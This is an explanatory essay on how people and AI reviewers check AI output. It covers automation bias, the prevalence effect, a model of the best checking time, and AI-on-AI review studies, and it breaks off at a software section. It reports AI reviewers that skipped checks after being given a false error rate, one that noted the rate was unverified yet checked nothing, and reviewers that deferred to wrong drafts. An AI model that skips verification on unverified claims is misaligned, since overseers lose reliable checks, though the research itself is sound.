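Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it persists with new AI tools, and its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. It can lead people to accept the tool's errors or to overlook problems it didn't flag.

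A recent experiment suggests that people can miss most of the well-hidden errors in AI output. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short Python programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct on two tasks, failed the automatic tests on two, and passed the tests but broke one of the written requirements on the other two. The researchers had told participants that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code.

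Participants readily noticed the failures that the tests exposed, but they found and fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence in the finished program at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time went on the repair. The 39% may be too high for ordinary work because, as Lijo notes, planted errors can be easier to find than natural ones.

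Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The researchers showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and participants fixed 51% of the hidden defects in the second round, up from 28%. Their confidence stayed about the same, so it still gave little indication of whether they had missed something.

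Wrong advice can mislead experts too. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

AI advice can also make people less willing to admit that they don't know (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*). The study used questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People given the advice answered more questions than people without it, but were right about a third as often and were nearly twice as confident. Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones helped, though people with the advice still said "I don't know" far less often than those without it. Because the advice was always wrong, the results show how badly reliance on AI can go, but not how often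 it goes badly.

General warnings, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", do not help much. They had the weakest and most mixed effects in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of 18 experiments by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026). Nearly all of the studies measured whether people relied on wrong output, but few measured whether they had tried to check it, so it is often unclear whether people didn't look for the error or looked and missed it.

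### Rare errors are easier to miss

Even people who look for errors find fewer of them when errors are rare, as in Feigh's comparison with airport screening. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues described it in 2005 in people searching images for a target, and later found it in newly trained screeners. Fatigue adds to the problem. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research showing that people detect fewer signals as the signals become rarer and the watch gets longer.

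*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When only one cell in ten was cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, even though they knew the proportion. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common.

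Adding more checkers did not help when one cell in ten was cancerous. Epping and colleagues used the majority judgement of seven people on each image, which usually reduces mistakes, but the majority missed even more cancerous cells than a single student did. If each checker is more likely to be wrong than right about a cancerous cell, most of the group will usually be wrong too.

When a better AI model makes errors rarer, checkers may miss a larger share of them. Suppose that 20 out of 100 drafts contain an error and the checker catches 80% of them, so four errors get through. A better model makes only 10 errors per 100 drafts, but the checker, who now sees errors less often, catches only 55% of them, so 4.5 get through. A large enough improvement in the model still reduces the number that get through. If the model makes only two errors per 100 drafts, at most two can get through, even if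 the checker catches none.

These catch rates are invented, and the step from images of cells to documents and code is an inference. Dissanayake and colleagues offer a little direct evidence. When a hidden defect came straight after a task on which the agent had visibly failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When the agent completed one task correctly in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11 cases, although those 11 came from six people.

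Organisations can counteract the effect by showing checkers errors more often. Epping and colleagues tested this on a platform where people label medical images and get feedback on some of them. In the images that needed labelling, 20% of the cells were cancerous. People missed fewer of these when half of the feedback images showed cancerous cells than when 20% did. An office could try the same thing by planting known errors in some AI drafts and then telling checkers which ones they missed. It could also use the results to measure the catch rate for its current model, which may differ from the rate for an older one.

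## Deciding how much to check

The longer somebody has checked a draft, the less likely they are to find an error in the next minute. Beyond some point, another minute of checking can be expected to save less than a minute, even though a small risk of error remains. Lijo calculates that point with a model built from the same quantities as the sum for assisted time.

### The best checking time

As before, q is the chance that a draft contains an error and R is the number of minutes a repair takes. The model also uses κ, the average number of minutes it takes to find an error, and c, the total number of minutes people lose when an error goes uncaught.

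Lijo assumes that checking has diminishing returns and describes them with a formula from Bernard Koopman's 1946 report for the US Navy on the theory of search. The chance of finding an existing error within V minutes is:

s = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

If κ is 5, five minutes of checking finds 63% of errors. Another five minutes finds 63% of the rest, so 14% of errors remain after ten minutes.

Suppose that the 90-minute brief takes 6 minutes to get from the AI, including specifying and waiting, and that 10% of drafts contain an error. Finding an error takes an average of κ = 5 minutes of checking, and repairing it takes 10. An error that gets through wastes 600 minutes, so each one the analyst finds and repairs saves 590. The expected saving from one more minute of checking is 590 minutes times the chance that an error remains, divided by κ.

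| Minutes already spent checking | Chance of an error still unfound | Expected saving from the next minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 11.8 minutes |
| 5 | 3.7% | 4.3 minutes |
| 10 | 1.4% | 1.6 minutes |
| 12.3 | 0.85% | 1 minute |
| 15 | 0.5% | 0.6 minutes |

The analyst should stop when the next minute is expected to save only one minute. The chance of an unfound error has then fallen to the checking threshold:

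checking threshold = κ ÷ (c − R)

In the example this is 5 ÷ 590, or 0.85%. If a tool's drafts contain errors less often than this, checking them costs more than it is expected to save. If they contain errors more often, the analyst should check until the risk has fallen to the threshold, which takes:

best checking time = κ × ln(q ÷ threshold)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. An error rate of 10% is 11.8 times the threshold, and the logarithm of 11.8 is about 2.5, so the best checking time is about 12 minutes. The analyst finds an error in about 9% of drafts, and repairs add an average of 0.9 minutes per brief, which brings the recorded time to about 19 minutes. Errors in the 0.85% of briefs that go out uncorrected add another 5 minutes per brief on average, for a total of about 24.

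Writing the brief without the AI tool took 90 minutes, so the tool saves about 66 minutes even after counting the errors that checking misses. It saves more if briefs written without it sometimes contain errors too.

Errors that waste more time justify more checking, but not in proportion. If an escaped error wasted 6,000 minutes instead of 600, the threshold would fall to 0.08% and the best checking time would rise from 12 minutes to 24.

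### What a more accurate AI model changes

Suppose a newer AI model makes an error in 1% of drafts instead of 10%. The best checking time falls from 12 minutes to less than one, and the recorded time from 19 minutes to 7. But 0.85% of briefs still go out with an error, because the analyst stops checking at the same level of risk as before. In Lijo's model, greater accuracy makes the work faster but not more reliable until the error rate drops below the threshold. If the AI made an error in only 0.1% of drafts, the analyst wouldn't check at all, and 0.1% of briefs would go out with an error.

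The checking time saved depends on the ratio of the old error rate to the new one, not on the difference in percentage points. With κ at 5 minutes, cutting the error rate from 10% to 1% saves about 11.5 minutes of checking per draft. Cutting it from 1% to 0.1% saves the same amount if errors are serious enough to justify checking even at a 0.1% error rate. The second improvement looks much smaller in accuracy scores.

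The number of errors can increase even if the share of briefs with errors does not. An analyst could finish about 25 briefs in an eight-hour day at 19 minutes each, or about 70 at 7 minutes each. If there were demand for 70 a day, the number sent out with an error would rise from about one a week to three. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors have severe consequences, gives a similar example. If AI triples the number of applications to a review agency and better screening halves the agency's error rate, the agency will approve 50% more harmful applications.

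### Misjudging the error rate

So far we have assumed that the analyst knows the error rate. Over-trust means believing that a tool errs less often than it does, and so checking too little. The table shows what happens if 10% of drafts contain an error but the analyst believes the rate is different.

| Analyst's belief | Checking time | Recorded time | Briefs sent with an error | Total time, including escaped errors |
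|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of drafts contain an error (correct) | 12 minutes | 19 minutes | 0.85% | 24 minutes |
| 1% contain an error | 1 minute | 7 minutes | 8.5% | 58 minutes |
| All drafts contain an error | 24 minutes | 31 minutes | 0.08% | 31 minutes |

The analyst who believes the rate is 1% appears to have saved 12 minutes compared with the one who is right, but costs everyone 34 minutes more overall. The analyst who expects an error in every draft wastes only 7. Both are wrong by a factor of ten. Over-trust costs more because the minutes it cuts are worth up to 11.8 minutes each, whereas a minute of excessive checking wastes one minute at most. Lijo gives a general formula for the loss:

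extra total time = κ × (m − 1 − ln m)

Here m is the factor by which the analyst underestimates the error rate, so m is 10 in the second row of the table and 0.1 in the third. The formula applies as long as the analyst still does some checking.

Recorded times cannot show whether an analyst trusts a tool too much, because an analyst using a better tool, who correctly believed that 1% of its drafts contained errors, would also take 7 minutes per brief.

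People have little information about how often a tool is wrong. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites evidence that users overestimate what language models know and rely on AI more when checking its output takes more effort. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, some people said they had checked AI results at first but stopped as they came to trust the tool. Others asked for the error rate, which the model of checking requires. One wrote, "I would want to know how frequently AI is wrong."

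Information about where a tool tends to fail may help more than a single error rate. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people got better at catching AI errors in three kinds of task after reading this sort of information. People don't always check answers independently, even when they have the means. In an experiment on searching for information with chatbots, *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but some who trusted chatbots highly accepted answers unchecked, and others asked the same chatbot to verify its answer.

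### How many audits it takes to stop checking

A low enough error rate would justify not checking at all, but somebody has to establish that the rate is that low. Suppose that an auditor examines a number of drafts and finds no errors. The more drafts the auditor has examined, the stronger the evidence that the rate is low. To be 95% confident that it is no higher than the threshold, the number of drafts, all without errors, has to be at least about:

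3 ÷ threshold

With a threshold of 0.85%, this comes to 352 drafts, which would take 176 hours to check if a thorough audit takes half an hour. The result covers only that tool and that kind of task, so an organisation would need to repeat the audits after switching models.

A tool with an acceptable error rate will often fail this test. If the true rate is 0.5%, well below the threshold, the chance of finding no errors in 352 drafts is only about 17%. After finding one error, the auditor would need to check about 560 drafts in total, with no further errors, to reach the same confidence. An auditor who catches only 80% of errors needs about 440 drafts with no errors found, instead of 352.

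The test is easier to pass when errors do less harm or checking takes longer, because both raise the error rate above which checking is worthwhile. In Lijo's experiment, described below, checking was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error, and about 67 drafts without errors would have been enough to show that it wasn't. All 140 briefs from a small Claude model were correct. They covered only 20 sets of filings, but if they count as independent, the error rate was below 2.1% with 95% confidence, so the drafts did not need checking at those stakes.

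### When the worker does not pay for the errors

An analyst who judges the tool correctly can still check too little if errors take up other people's time. Suppose that an escaped error takes up 600 minutes in total, but only 60 of them are the analyst's. If the analyst counts only those 60, the threshold becomes 5 ÷ (60 − 10), or 10%. One draft in ten contains an error, so checking no longer saves the analyst time. On average, sending the draft unchecked takes 12 minutes of the analyst's time, including their share of the errors, and 66 minutes of everyone's time combined, compared with 24 with proper checking.

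Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, study this conflict in a broader model. A worker can do a task by hand, use an AI tool and check the result, or use the tool and submit the result unchecked. A worker who finds an error redoes the task by hand. The worker picks the option that is best for them, weighing the chance of a correct result against the effort. The researchers then calculate how the employer fares.

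In the illustrative example, the worker gets the task right 75% of the time and the AI 65% of the time. Getting it right instead of wrong is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer. The employer bears only 30% of the cost of the worker's effort.

Suppose a worker who is poor at spotting AI errors needs 1.5 units of effort to do a task by hand. Submitting the AI's work unchecked saves that effort but lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points, a loss of 1.4 units for the worker. The worker correctly judges that this leaves them 0.1 units ahead. But the employer loses 2.6 units from the lower success rate and gains only 0.45 from the saved effort, so it ends up 2.15 units worse off.

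Small differences in checking skill can also change which option a worker picks. Huang and colleagues measure this skill on a scale from 0 to 1. Among workers who need only 1 unit of effort to do a task by hand, one with a skill of 0.35 does every task by hand, while one with a skill of 0.36 gives every task to the AI and checks the results. The switch is abrupt because the benefit of using the tool is proportional to the share of tasks given to it, so a worker does best by delegating all of them or none.

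The better checker succeeds 74% of the time, compared with 75% for the other worker. The saved effort is just enough to make up for the difference for the worker, but not for the employer. A worker with a skill of 0.6 succeeds about 78% of the time with the tool, and both the worker and the employer gain.

A more accurate AI model can lower the quality of some people's work. Suppose the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%. A worker who is poor at checking and had been doing the task by hand, with 75% success, now finds it worthwhile to send off the AI's work unchecked, and their success rate falls to 70%. Quality falls for more workers when people overestimate the AI's accuracy or are short of time, since time pressure can lead people who would rather do the work by hand to delegate it without checking.

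Huang and colleagues also consider what an employer can do about this. Giving workers a larger share of the benefit from a correct result has mixed effects, because it reduces the employer's share and does not improve every worker's behaviour. Paying workers directly for checking reduces the number whose work falls in quality, but the employer has to be able to observe the checking.

The model is theoretical, so it isn't evidence of how often any of this happens. Huang and colleagues relaxed many of its assumptions, and the losses for employers persisted. For example, they added a penalty that rises with the share of work delegated, which led some workers to delegate only part of it. They also fitted the model to data from one clinician who diagnosed 38 patient cases, but only to illustrate its use. The clinician agreed fully with the experts on 17 cases when working alone and on 15 with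 AI help, which cut the time taken by about a third.

Experiments suggest that people rely less on AI when mistakes have consequences for them. When Marcoccia and colleagues rewarded accuracy, participants asked for AI advice less often and overrode it more.

### Where the checking model is too simple

Lijo assumes that a draft contains at most one error that matters. Longer drafts have room for more, and a checker with a fixed amount of time is less likely to find even a single error in them. A checker who verifies three of the nine figures in a brief has a one-in-three chance of finding a single wrong one. If the checker verifies three figures in a report with 90, the chance is one in thirty.

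*More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) found the same pattern in experiments that checked random samples of claims with known answers. A partial check revealed least when a long text contained only a few errors. The paper recommends checking more claims as texts get longer, or limiting their length. The experiments assumed that the checker always judged a sampled claim correctly, but people sometimes make mistakes.

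The formula for diminishing returns is also an assumption. A person who compares every figure in a short brief with its source eventually has nothing left to check and may have found every error. When Lijo tried other curves, the best checking time no longer followed the logarithm, but Lijo proves that over-trust never makes the work slower or more accurate, whatever the curve. The result that the error rate is constant above the threshold is less secure. If the analyst stops as soon as they find an error, instead of checking for a fixed time, better drafts lead to slightly more escaped errors. In that case, 0.60% of briefs go out with an error when 30% of drafts contain one, and 0.84% when only 2% do.

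A more serious problem is that the model assumes errors are equally easy to find however rare they are. This ignores the prevalence effect, which is that people miss more targets when targets are rare. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people in the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

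*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to see why people miss more targets when targets are rare. People's ability to tell targets from everything else did not reliably change, but they needed more evidence before reporting a rare one. This shift was larger when experimenters told people after every image whether they had been right, probably because the feedback kept confirming that there had been nothing to find. The true shift may be smaller than the average, because the largest shifts came from small studies.

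If AI errors behave like these targets, a better AI model can also raise the checking threshold. Suppose the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, but finding an error now takes 10 minutes on average instead of 5. The threshold doubles to 1.7%, so about twice as many briefs go out with an error. The better model is still worth having in this example, because the total time per brief falls from 24 minutes to 18.

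Finally, the model counts a minute of checking as one minute, but when other work is waiting, each minute also delays that work. *Queue & AI* (2026) models this situation separately and arrives at the same kind of rule, in which the reviewer passes drafts below a risk threshold unchecked and checks the others for a time that grows with the logarithm of the risk. A longer queue raises the threshold, so more drafts go unchecked. If the queue made each of the analyst's minutes count double, the threshold in the brief example would rise to about 1.7% and the best checking time would fall from 12 minutes to 9.

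### An experiment with AI reviewers

In October 2026, Lijo tested parts of the model on AI reviewers checking AI drafts. Companies already use such reviewers, but the results are not direct evidence about people. Lijo is an independent researcher who works on Rōmy, which makes AI software. Claude helped substantially in preparing the paper, and the drafters and the reviewer were also Claude models. The experiment was small and could detect only large effects, although Lijo fixed the hypotheses and analysis before the main run.

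The task was the one-page brief, which had nine figures from three companies' financial filings. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the drafts. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so checking the whole brief took nine lookups. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each escaped error as 600. Checking everything would take 27 minutes, which was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

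When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, as the model predicts. But in 96% of 120 reviews, it made either no lookups or all nine. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three-quarters of the reviews, and at 10% or more it always checked everything. A partial check would have been useful, since a single lookup found about a third of the planted errors. Lijo estimates that one lookup at a 5% error rate would have saved about four minutes per draft compared with checking everything or nothing.

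In another test, 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure. When the reviewer had the correct rate, it found all of the errors in 40 drafts. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3%, it made no lookups on 29 of the same drafts, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The instructions counted each of those briefs as 600 minutes lost. By the instructions' figures, the reduced checking saved 21 minutes per brief but lost 135 minutes to errors. It would have saved time overall only if each brief with a wrong figure lost less than about 95 minutes.

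The false rate did not make the reviewer worse at recognising errors. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. All the errors it missed were in lines it had not looked up. Given a rate of 3% and those costs, skipping the check was the right response to its instructions.

When Lijo repeated the test and told the AI reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, 17.5% of the briefs still went out with a wrong figure. In 26 of those 40 reviews, the reviewer noted that the 3% error rate was unverified but checked nothing. Anyone who gives an AI reviewer an error rate should therefore first measure it by auditing drafts of the same kind.

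## Making AI output cheaper to check

In Lijo's model of checking, a more accurate AI tool saves time, but the same share of errors gets through until the tool is accurate enough to use without checking. Making errors easier to find saves time and also lets fewer errors through. If the analyst with the one-page brief took an average of 2.5 minutes to find an error instead of 5, the best checking time would fall from about 12 minutes to 8, and half as many briefs would go out with an error.

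### What makes an output checkable

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023), a paper on when AI explanations improve people's decisions, gives the example of a maze. If an AI tool reports only that the maze has a way through, people have to trust it or solve the maze themselves. If the tool also draws the route, they can trace it in seconds.

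Accountants check that the entries in a ledger add up to the closing balance, and programmers similarly check that code passes its test suite, a set of automated checks on what the program does. These checks take little time but cover only part of the work. For example, a ledger still balances if an AI tool files a £500 train fare under rent.

A route drawn by the tool can confirm that a maze has a way through, but if the route runs through a wall, the maze may still have another. A small change to the question can also make checking harder. If the tool has to pick the nearest of three exits, Fok and Weld expect that drawing one route will not help much, because the person needs to compare the shortest routes to all three.

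Checking takes nearly as long as doing the work when the output contains nothing a person can test. To judge whether a summary of research is fair, a reader has to know the papers, including any that the summary leaves out. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* describes the steps in checking a scientific argument, including finding the claims and the evidence for each, working out the unstated assumptions, and deciding whether the evidence supports the claims. Decisions about the structure of a large program are also hard to check. No test shows whether a company should split its software into separate services, and the consequences may take years to appear.

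### Why most explanations do not help

AI tools often explain their answers, but an explanation makes checking easier only if it contains evidence that the answer is right. Fok and Weld collected 29 published results on people making decisions with AI advice and an explanation, and looked at whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone.

In 24 of the 29 cases, the explanation gave people no way to verify the AI's answer. Most of these explanations showed which words or factors had influenced the AI. In 21 of the 24, the person and AI together failed to beat the better of the two working alone. In the other three, the pair beat both, but it also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. In the remaining five cases, the explanation let people verify the answer, and the pair beat both every time. Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves, after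 the results were out, so the pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

Highlighting the text behind an AI tool's answer can help people check some answers but mislead them about others. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source that names Ulm is enough to confirm the answer. If someone asks whether a film review is positive, the tool may answer yes and highlight praise for the special effects, which makes the answer look reasonable even though the review ends by calling the film terrible.

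Even a tool that is usually wrong can raise accuracy if its answers are easy to verify. Fok and Weld imagine a person who classifies 80% of images correctly and an AI that gets only 10% right. If the person can always tell when the AI is right and classifies the other images alone, their accuracy rises to 82%. But the person would have to check 100 suggestions to avoid classifying ten images, so the tool would save time only if each check took less than a tenth of the time needed to classify an image.

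Microsoft's *Verification-focused explanations*, a design guide based on this research, recommends showing evidence that helps users verify the output. It also warns that attempts to reduce over-reliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with the tool's intended users.

### Citations and stated confidence

Ahuja's *The Checking Problem* measured how much citations and confidence ratings reduce what a person has to review. It covered six kinds of document work: extracting fixed fields, screening names against a list, reconciling balances, categorising clients under financial rules, summarising a filing, and comparing terms across several filings. Ahuja ran each on four AI models, three times in each of three set-ups, and scored 5,093 items of output.

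In the plain set-up, the model just did the task. In another, it had to cite a source passage for each item, state its confidence, and decline to answer where the document didn't support an answer. In the most elaborate set-up, the model also reread its output against the source and corrected it.

Ahuja then calculated how many items a person would have to review, starting with those with the lowest confidence, to keep errors in the unreviewed output to at most 1% of items. Ahuja chose the confidence cut-off using half of the cases and applied it to the other half, because choosing it after seeing the errors would understate the review needed in practice.

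| Set-up | Items a person must review | Stayed within the 1% error limit | Average running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 20 of 20 configurations | 9.7 seconds |
| Citations and confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| Citations, confidence and self-checking | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

Self-checking did not make the output more accurate, as about 94.8% of items were correct with it and without it. This is a stronger objection than the delay or the breaches of the error limit. Ahuja concludes that self-checking took 2.3 times as long as the plain set-up and was the only set-up to break the limit. But the set-up with citations and confidence also exceeded the limit in three configurations, one fewer than self-checking. The delay hardly matters, since 12 seconds of computing is trivial beside a person's reviewing time.

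The study had no human reviewers, and its percentages count items rather than review time. If the low-confidence items also take the longest to check, reviewing 49% of all items could take much more than half the time needed to review everything.

A program can check whether a cited passage appears in the source. In Ahuja's tests on real fund filings, about 7% of the passages cited in summaries and 8% of those cited in comparisons did not appear in the filing. A person still has to decide whether a real passage supports the claim, and checking citations does not show what a summary left out.

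### Smaller pieces

Splitting work into small pieces lets a checker examine one at a time. *Epistemic Infrastructures* proposes that researchers publish a "blueprint" beside each paper, a diagram of every claim with its evidence and assumptions. A reviewer who doubts one claim can go straight to its evidence. The author does the extra work once, and every later reader benefits. But deciding how to divide an argument takes expert judgement, and the proposal is still a prototype. No one has yet measured how much time it saves.

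Programmers already submit code in separate changes to make it easier to check. But changes that are each correct can still fail when combined, for example if one part of a program sends prices in pence and another expects pounds, so somebody also has to check that the changes work together.

### Automated tests

Automated tests can check code in seconds, as often as needed, but they miss whatever nobody thought to test. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined fixes that AI agents had written for real bug reports in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Of 14,446 fixes that passed the benchmark's tests, 18.6% failed a stronger set of tests.

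Some of those fixes may have been good enough. Shen and colleagues examined 55 they had classed as wrong, and in 32 cases the bug report may not have required what the stronger test checked. Writing better tests also takes time, which should be counted as part of checking. If the same AI tool writes both the code and its tests, it can misread the request in the same way in both.

### Machine-checked proofs

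A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 connected with the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that it came as 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean, without a paper. A person reading one line a second, day and night, would need more than six months to read it.

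The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified Claude's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis the day after it was announced. They confirmed both the proof and its formal statement, according to *Mathematicians Certify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (Faisal, 2026). The statement needs its own check because Lean establishes only that the proof proves the formal statement, which may not match what its author meant.

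AI tools often make mistakes when they write formal statements. *From 67% to 97%* (igorrivin, 2026) describes a test of Aristotle, an AI theorem prover, on 823 problems from a well-known analysis textbook. Aristotle produced a complete, machine-checked proof for 97.6% of them, but only 67.3% of the formal statements matched the problem in the book. In the other cases it had proved a different theorem.

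A formal statement can differ from the intended claim in small ways. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) explain that a claim about positive integers changes if the formal version also allows zero, and that Lean's subtraction on natural numbers gives 0 for 2 − 3. They ran automated checkers over five sets of formal problems and their variants. The checkers raised 4,833 warnings, of which 398 were proven defects, such as contradictory assumptions that make any conclusion provable. Some of the sets overlap, so these counts do not give an error rate.

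AI self-checks can miss such mistakes. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a Lean library for the theory of machine learning, reports three wrong statements that survived several rounds of AI checking until a person constructed counterexamples. The paper recommends that people review every statement before anyone tries to prove it.

Proofs about software have the same weakness, because somebody has to write a formal specification of what the program should do. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) audited reference specifications for a set of programming problems and found 21 based on a misinterpretation of the plain-language description.

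Reading a formal statement usually takes far less time than reading a long proof. Formal proof saves the most time in mathematics, where the research group Epoch AI now tests models on open conjectures by requiring a Lean proof of each conjecture or its negation. Most office work cannot be checked this way, because nobody can write "this summary is fair" as a formal statement.

### Sending only the risky items to people

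An organisation can also sort work by risk and have people review only part of it. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RADAR that approves some code changes automatically. Over a year, changes per developer at Meta had risen by 51%, mostly because of AI agents, and the share that people reviewed within 24 hours had fallen.

RADAR applies several filters, and a change that fails one goes to a human reviewer:

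1. **Source.** If a script makes the same predictable edit everywhere, Meta approves the script once. AI-written changes face more checks. Those from Meta's RACER tool, for example, qualify only if that type of task has caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and if people have rarely rejected or reversed its changes.
2. **Location.** RADAR excludes open-source code and code subject to financial-reporting law.
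3. **Risk score.** A machine-learning model predicts how likely the change is to cause a production incident. For changes written by people, only the safest 5% qualify by default. For AI tasks with a good record, the cut-off can be the safest 50%.
4. **AI review.** A language model reads the code. It must rate its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher and find only safe kinds of edit, such as removing unused code.
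5. **Tests.** Automated checks have to pass.

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and put 331,720 of them into use. Developers later reversed the changes it reviewed at a third of the rate of other changes, and these changes caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. Their median time waiting for and undergoing review was 35% lower than for changes that people reviewed. Adams and colleagues also report that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%", which cannot be literally true, because no duration can fall by more than 100%.

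Part of the safety difference comes from selection, since RADAR handles changes that Meta already expects to be safe. Adams and colleagues give the example of a risk-score setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. At that setting, the unflagged 90% would cause incidents at about one-thirteenth the rate of the flagged changes, even if both groups got the same review. A fairer test would randomly send half of the changes that pass all the filters to human reviewers.

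Selection affects the 35% too, because simple changes are probably quicker to review anyway. The figure also measures how long changes wait, not how many minutes reviewers spend on them. Reviewers save time on every change that needs no human review, but Adams and colleagues do not report how much time this saves.

### AI checking AI

An AI reviewer saves people time only if it catches errors that the AI writer missed. Suppose 10% of the one-page briefs contain an error. If an AI reviewer cuts this to 2%, Lijo's formula implies that the analyst's best checking time falls by about 8 minutes. If the reviewer overlooks most of the same errors as the writer and cuts the rate only to 7%, the best checking time falls by less than 2 minutes. In that second case, an analyst who skips the check because of the AI review will send out 7% of briefs with an error.

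Reading the draft can also mislead reviewers. Zhang and Shrestha (2026), in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, tested 48 pairs of AI models on questions in mathematics, general knowledge, coding and reasoning. One model answered, and the other read the answer and either kept or corrected it. They tested each pair in both orders, which gave 96 combinations.

The reviewed answers were more accurate than the stronger model's own answers in only 9 of the 96 combinations, and the process used 2.6 to 2.8 times as much computing. In mathematics, review by a model called Qwen3-8B raised a weaker model's accuracy by 33.2 percentage points, but Qwen3-8B scored 6.4 points higher than the reviewed answers when it answered the questions itself.

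Reviewers tended to follow the draft even when they could have solved the problem themselves. On questions where the reviewer was right on its own and the first model was wrong, the final answer was right only 40% of the time when the stronger model reviewed, and 17% when the weaker one did. For example, one model correctly counted 11 primes on its own, then accepted a draft that had missed the last one. It worked better to have both models answer separately and use a small program to choose between the answers. This was 1.2 points more accurate than the stronger model alone.

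The models in this experiment were fairly small, and a program could grade the answers to all the questions. Newer and larger models may be misled less often by a wrong draft, but *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) found a similar pattern with more capable models. Zhang and Shrestha note that review by Claude Opus 4.7 raised the pass rate of code written by OpenAI's Codex from 71.6% to 89.7%, while Claude alone reached 91.4%. Review by Codex made Claude's code worse.

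AI reviewers that can run code still miss many errors. Shen and colleagues had three Claude models, each at three effort levels, review 90 fixes that had passed a benchmark's tests. Across the nine combinations, the reviewers accepted 59% of the wrong fixes and rejected 9% of the correct ones. The best combination, Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort, still accepted 45% of the wrong ones.

Suppose that 17 out of 100 fixes that pass the tests are wrong, roughly the share Shen and colleagues found for the project they studied. At the average rates, the AI reviewer would reject about 14 fixes, half of them correct, and let 10 wrong ones through. A person who checked only the rejected fixes would have much less to read but would miss those 10, which are more than half of the errors.

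Litvak's test with planted errors showed that different models do not all miss the same errors, so checking with several helps to some extent. The frontier models in that test cost about four cents per error caught, so running several is cheap, although someone has to deal with any false alarms. Adding models does not help with errors they all miss, such as the omissions that no system caught.

Reviewing AI output takes money and time even when the output has no errors. Lijo compared two ways of producing briefs from the same 20 sets of company filings. In one, a cheaper model, Claude Haiku 5.5, drafted the briefs and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reviewed them. In the other, Sonnet wrote the briefs alone. Drafting with Haiku and reviewing with Sonnet cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long. Sonnet checked every figure in all 20 drafts and corrected none, because Haiku had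 made no errors.

The comparison shows how much review adds to the cost of an easy task, but not how well it performs on work that contains mistakes. The added cost was trivial, since all 540 AI sessions in Lijo's experiments cost $9.27 in total at list prices. An AI review that found no errors would be worth that cost if it justified less human checking, but the evidence that these briefs needed no checking came from auditing 140 drafts against the filings.

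## Working the estimate for software

Software teams keep good records of who checks what, because their systems log each change on its way to users. A developer, or an AI agent working for one, edits the code and saves each batch of edits as a commit. When the work is finished, the developer opens a pull request, which proposes adding the commits to the shared version of the program. In code review, colleagues read the changes, comment, ask for corrections and decide whether to approve them. Merging adds an approved change to the shared version, which the team periodically packages as a release for users to install.

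A different person or tool checks the code at each stage. The author reads the AI's draft and tries it out, automated tests run on the pull request, and a reviewer reads the changes. Whoever prepares the release tries the whole program, and users find the errors that remain. A study that stops timing when the author finishes therefore counts only the first of these checks.

### Writing the change

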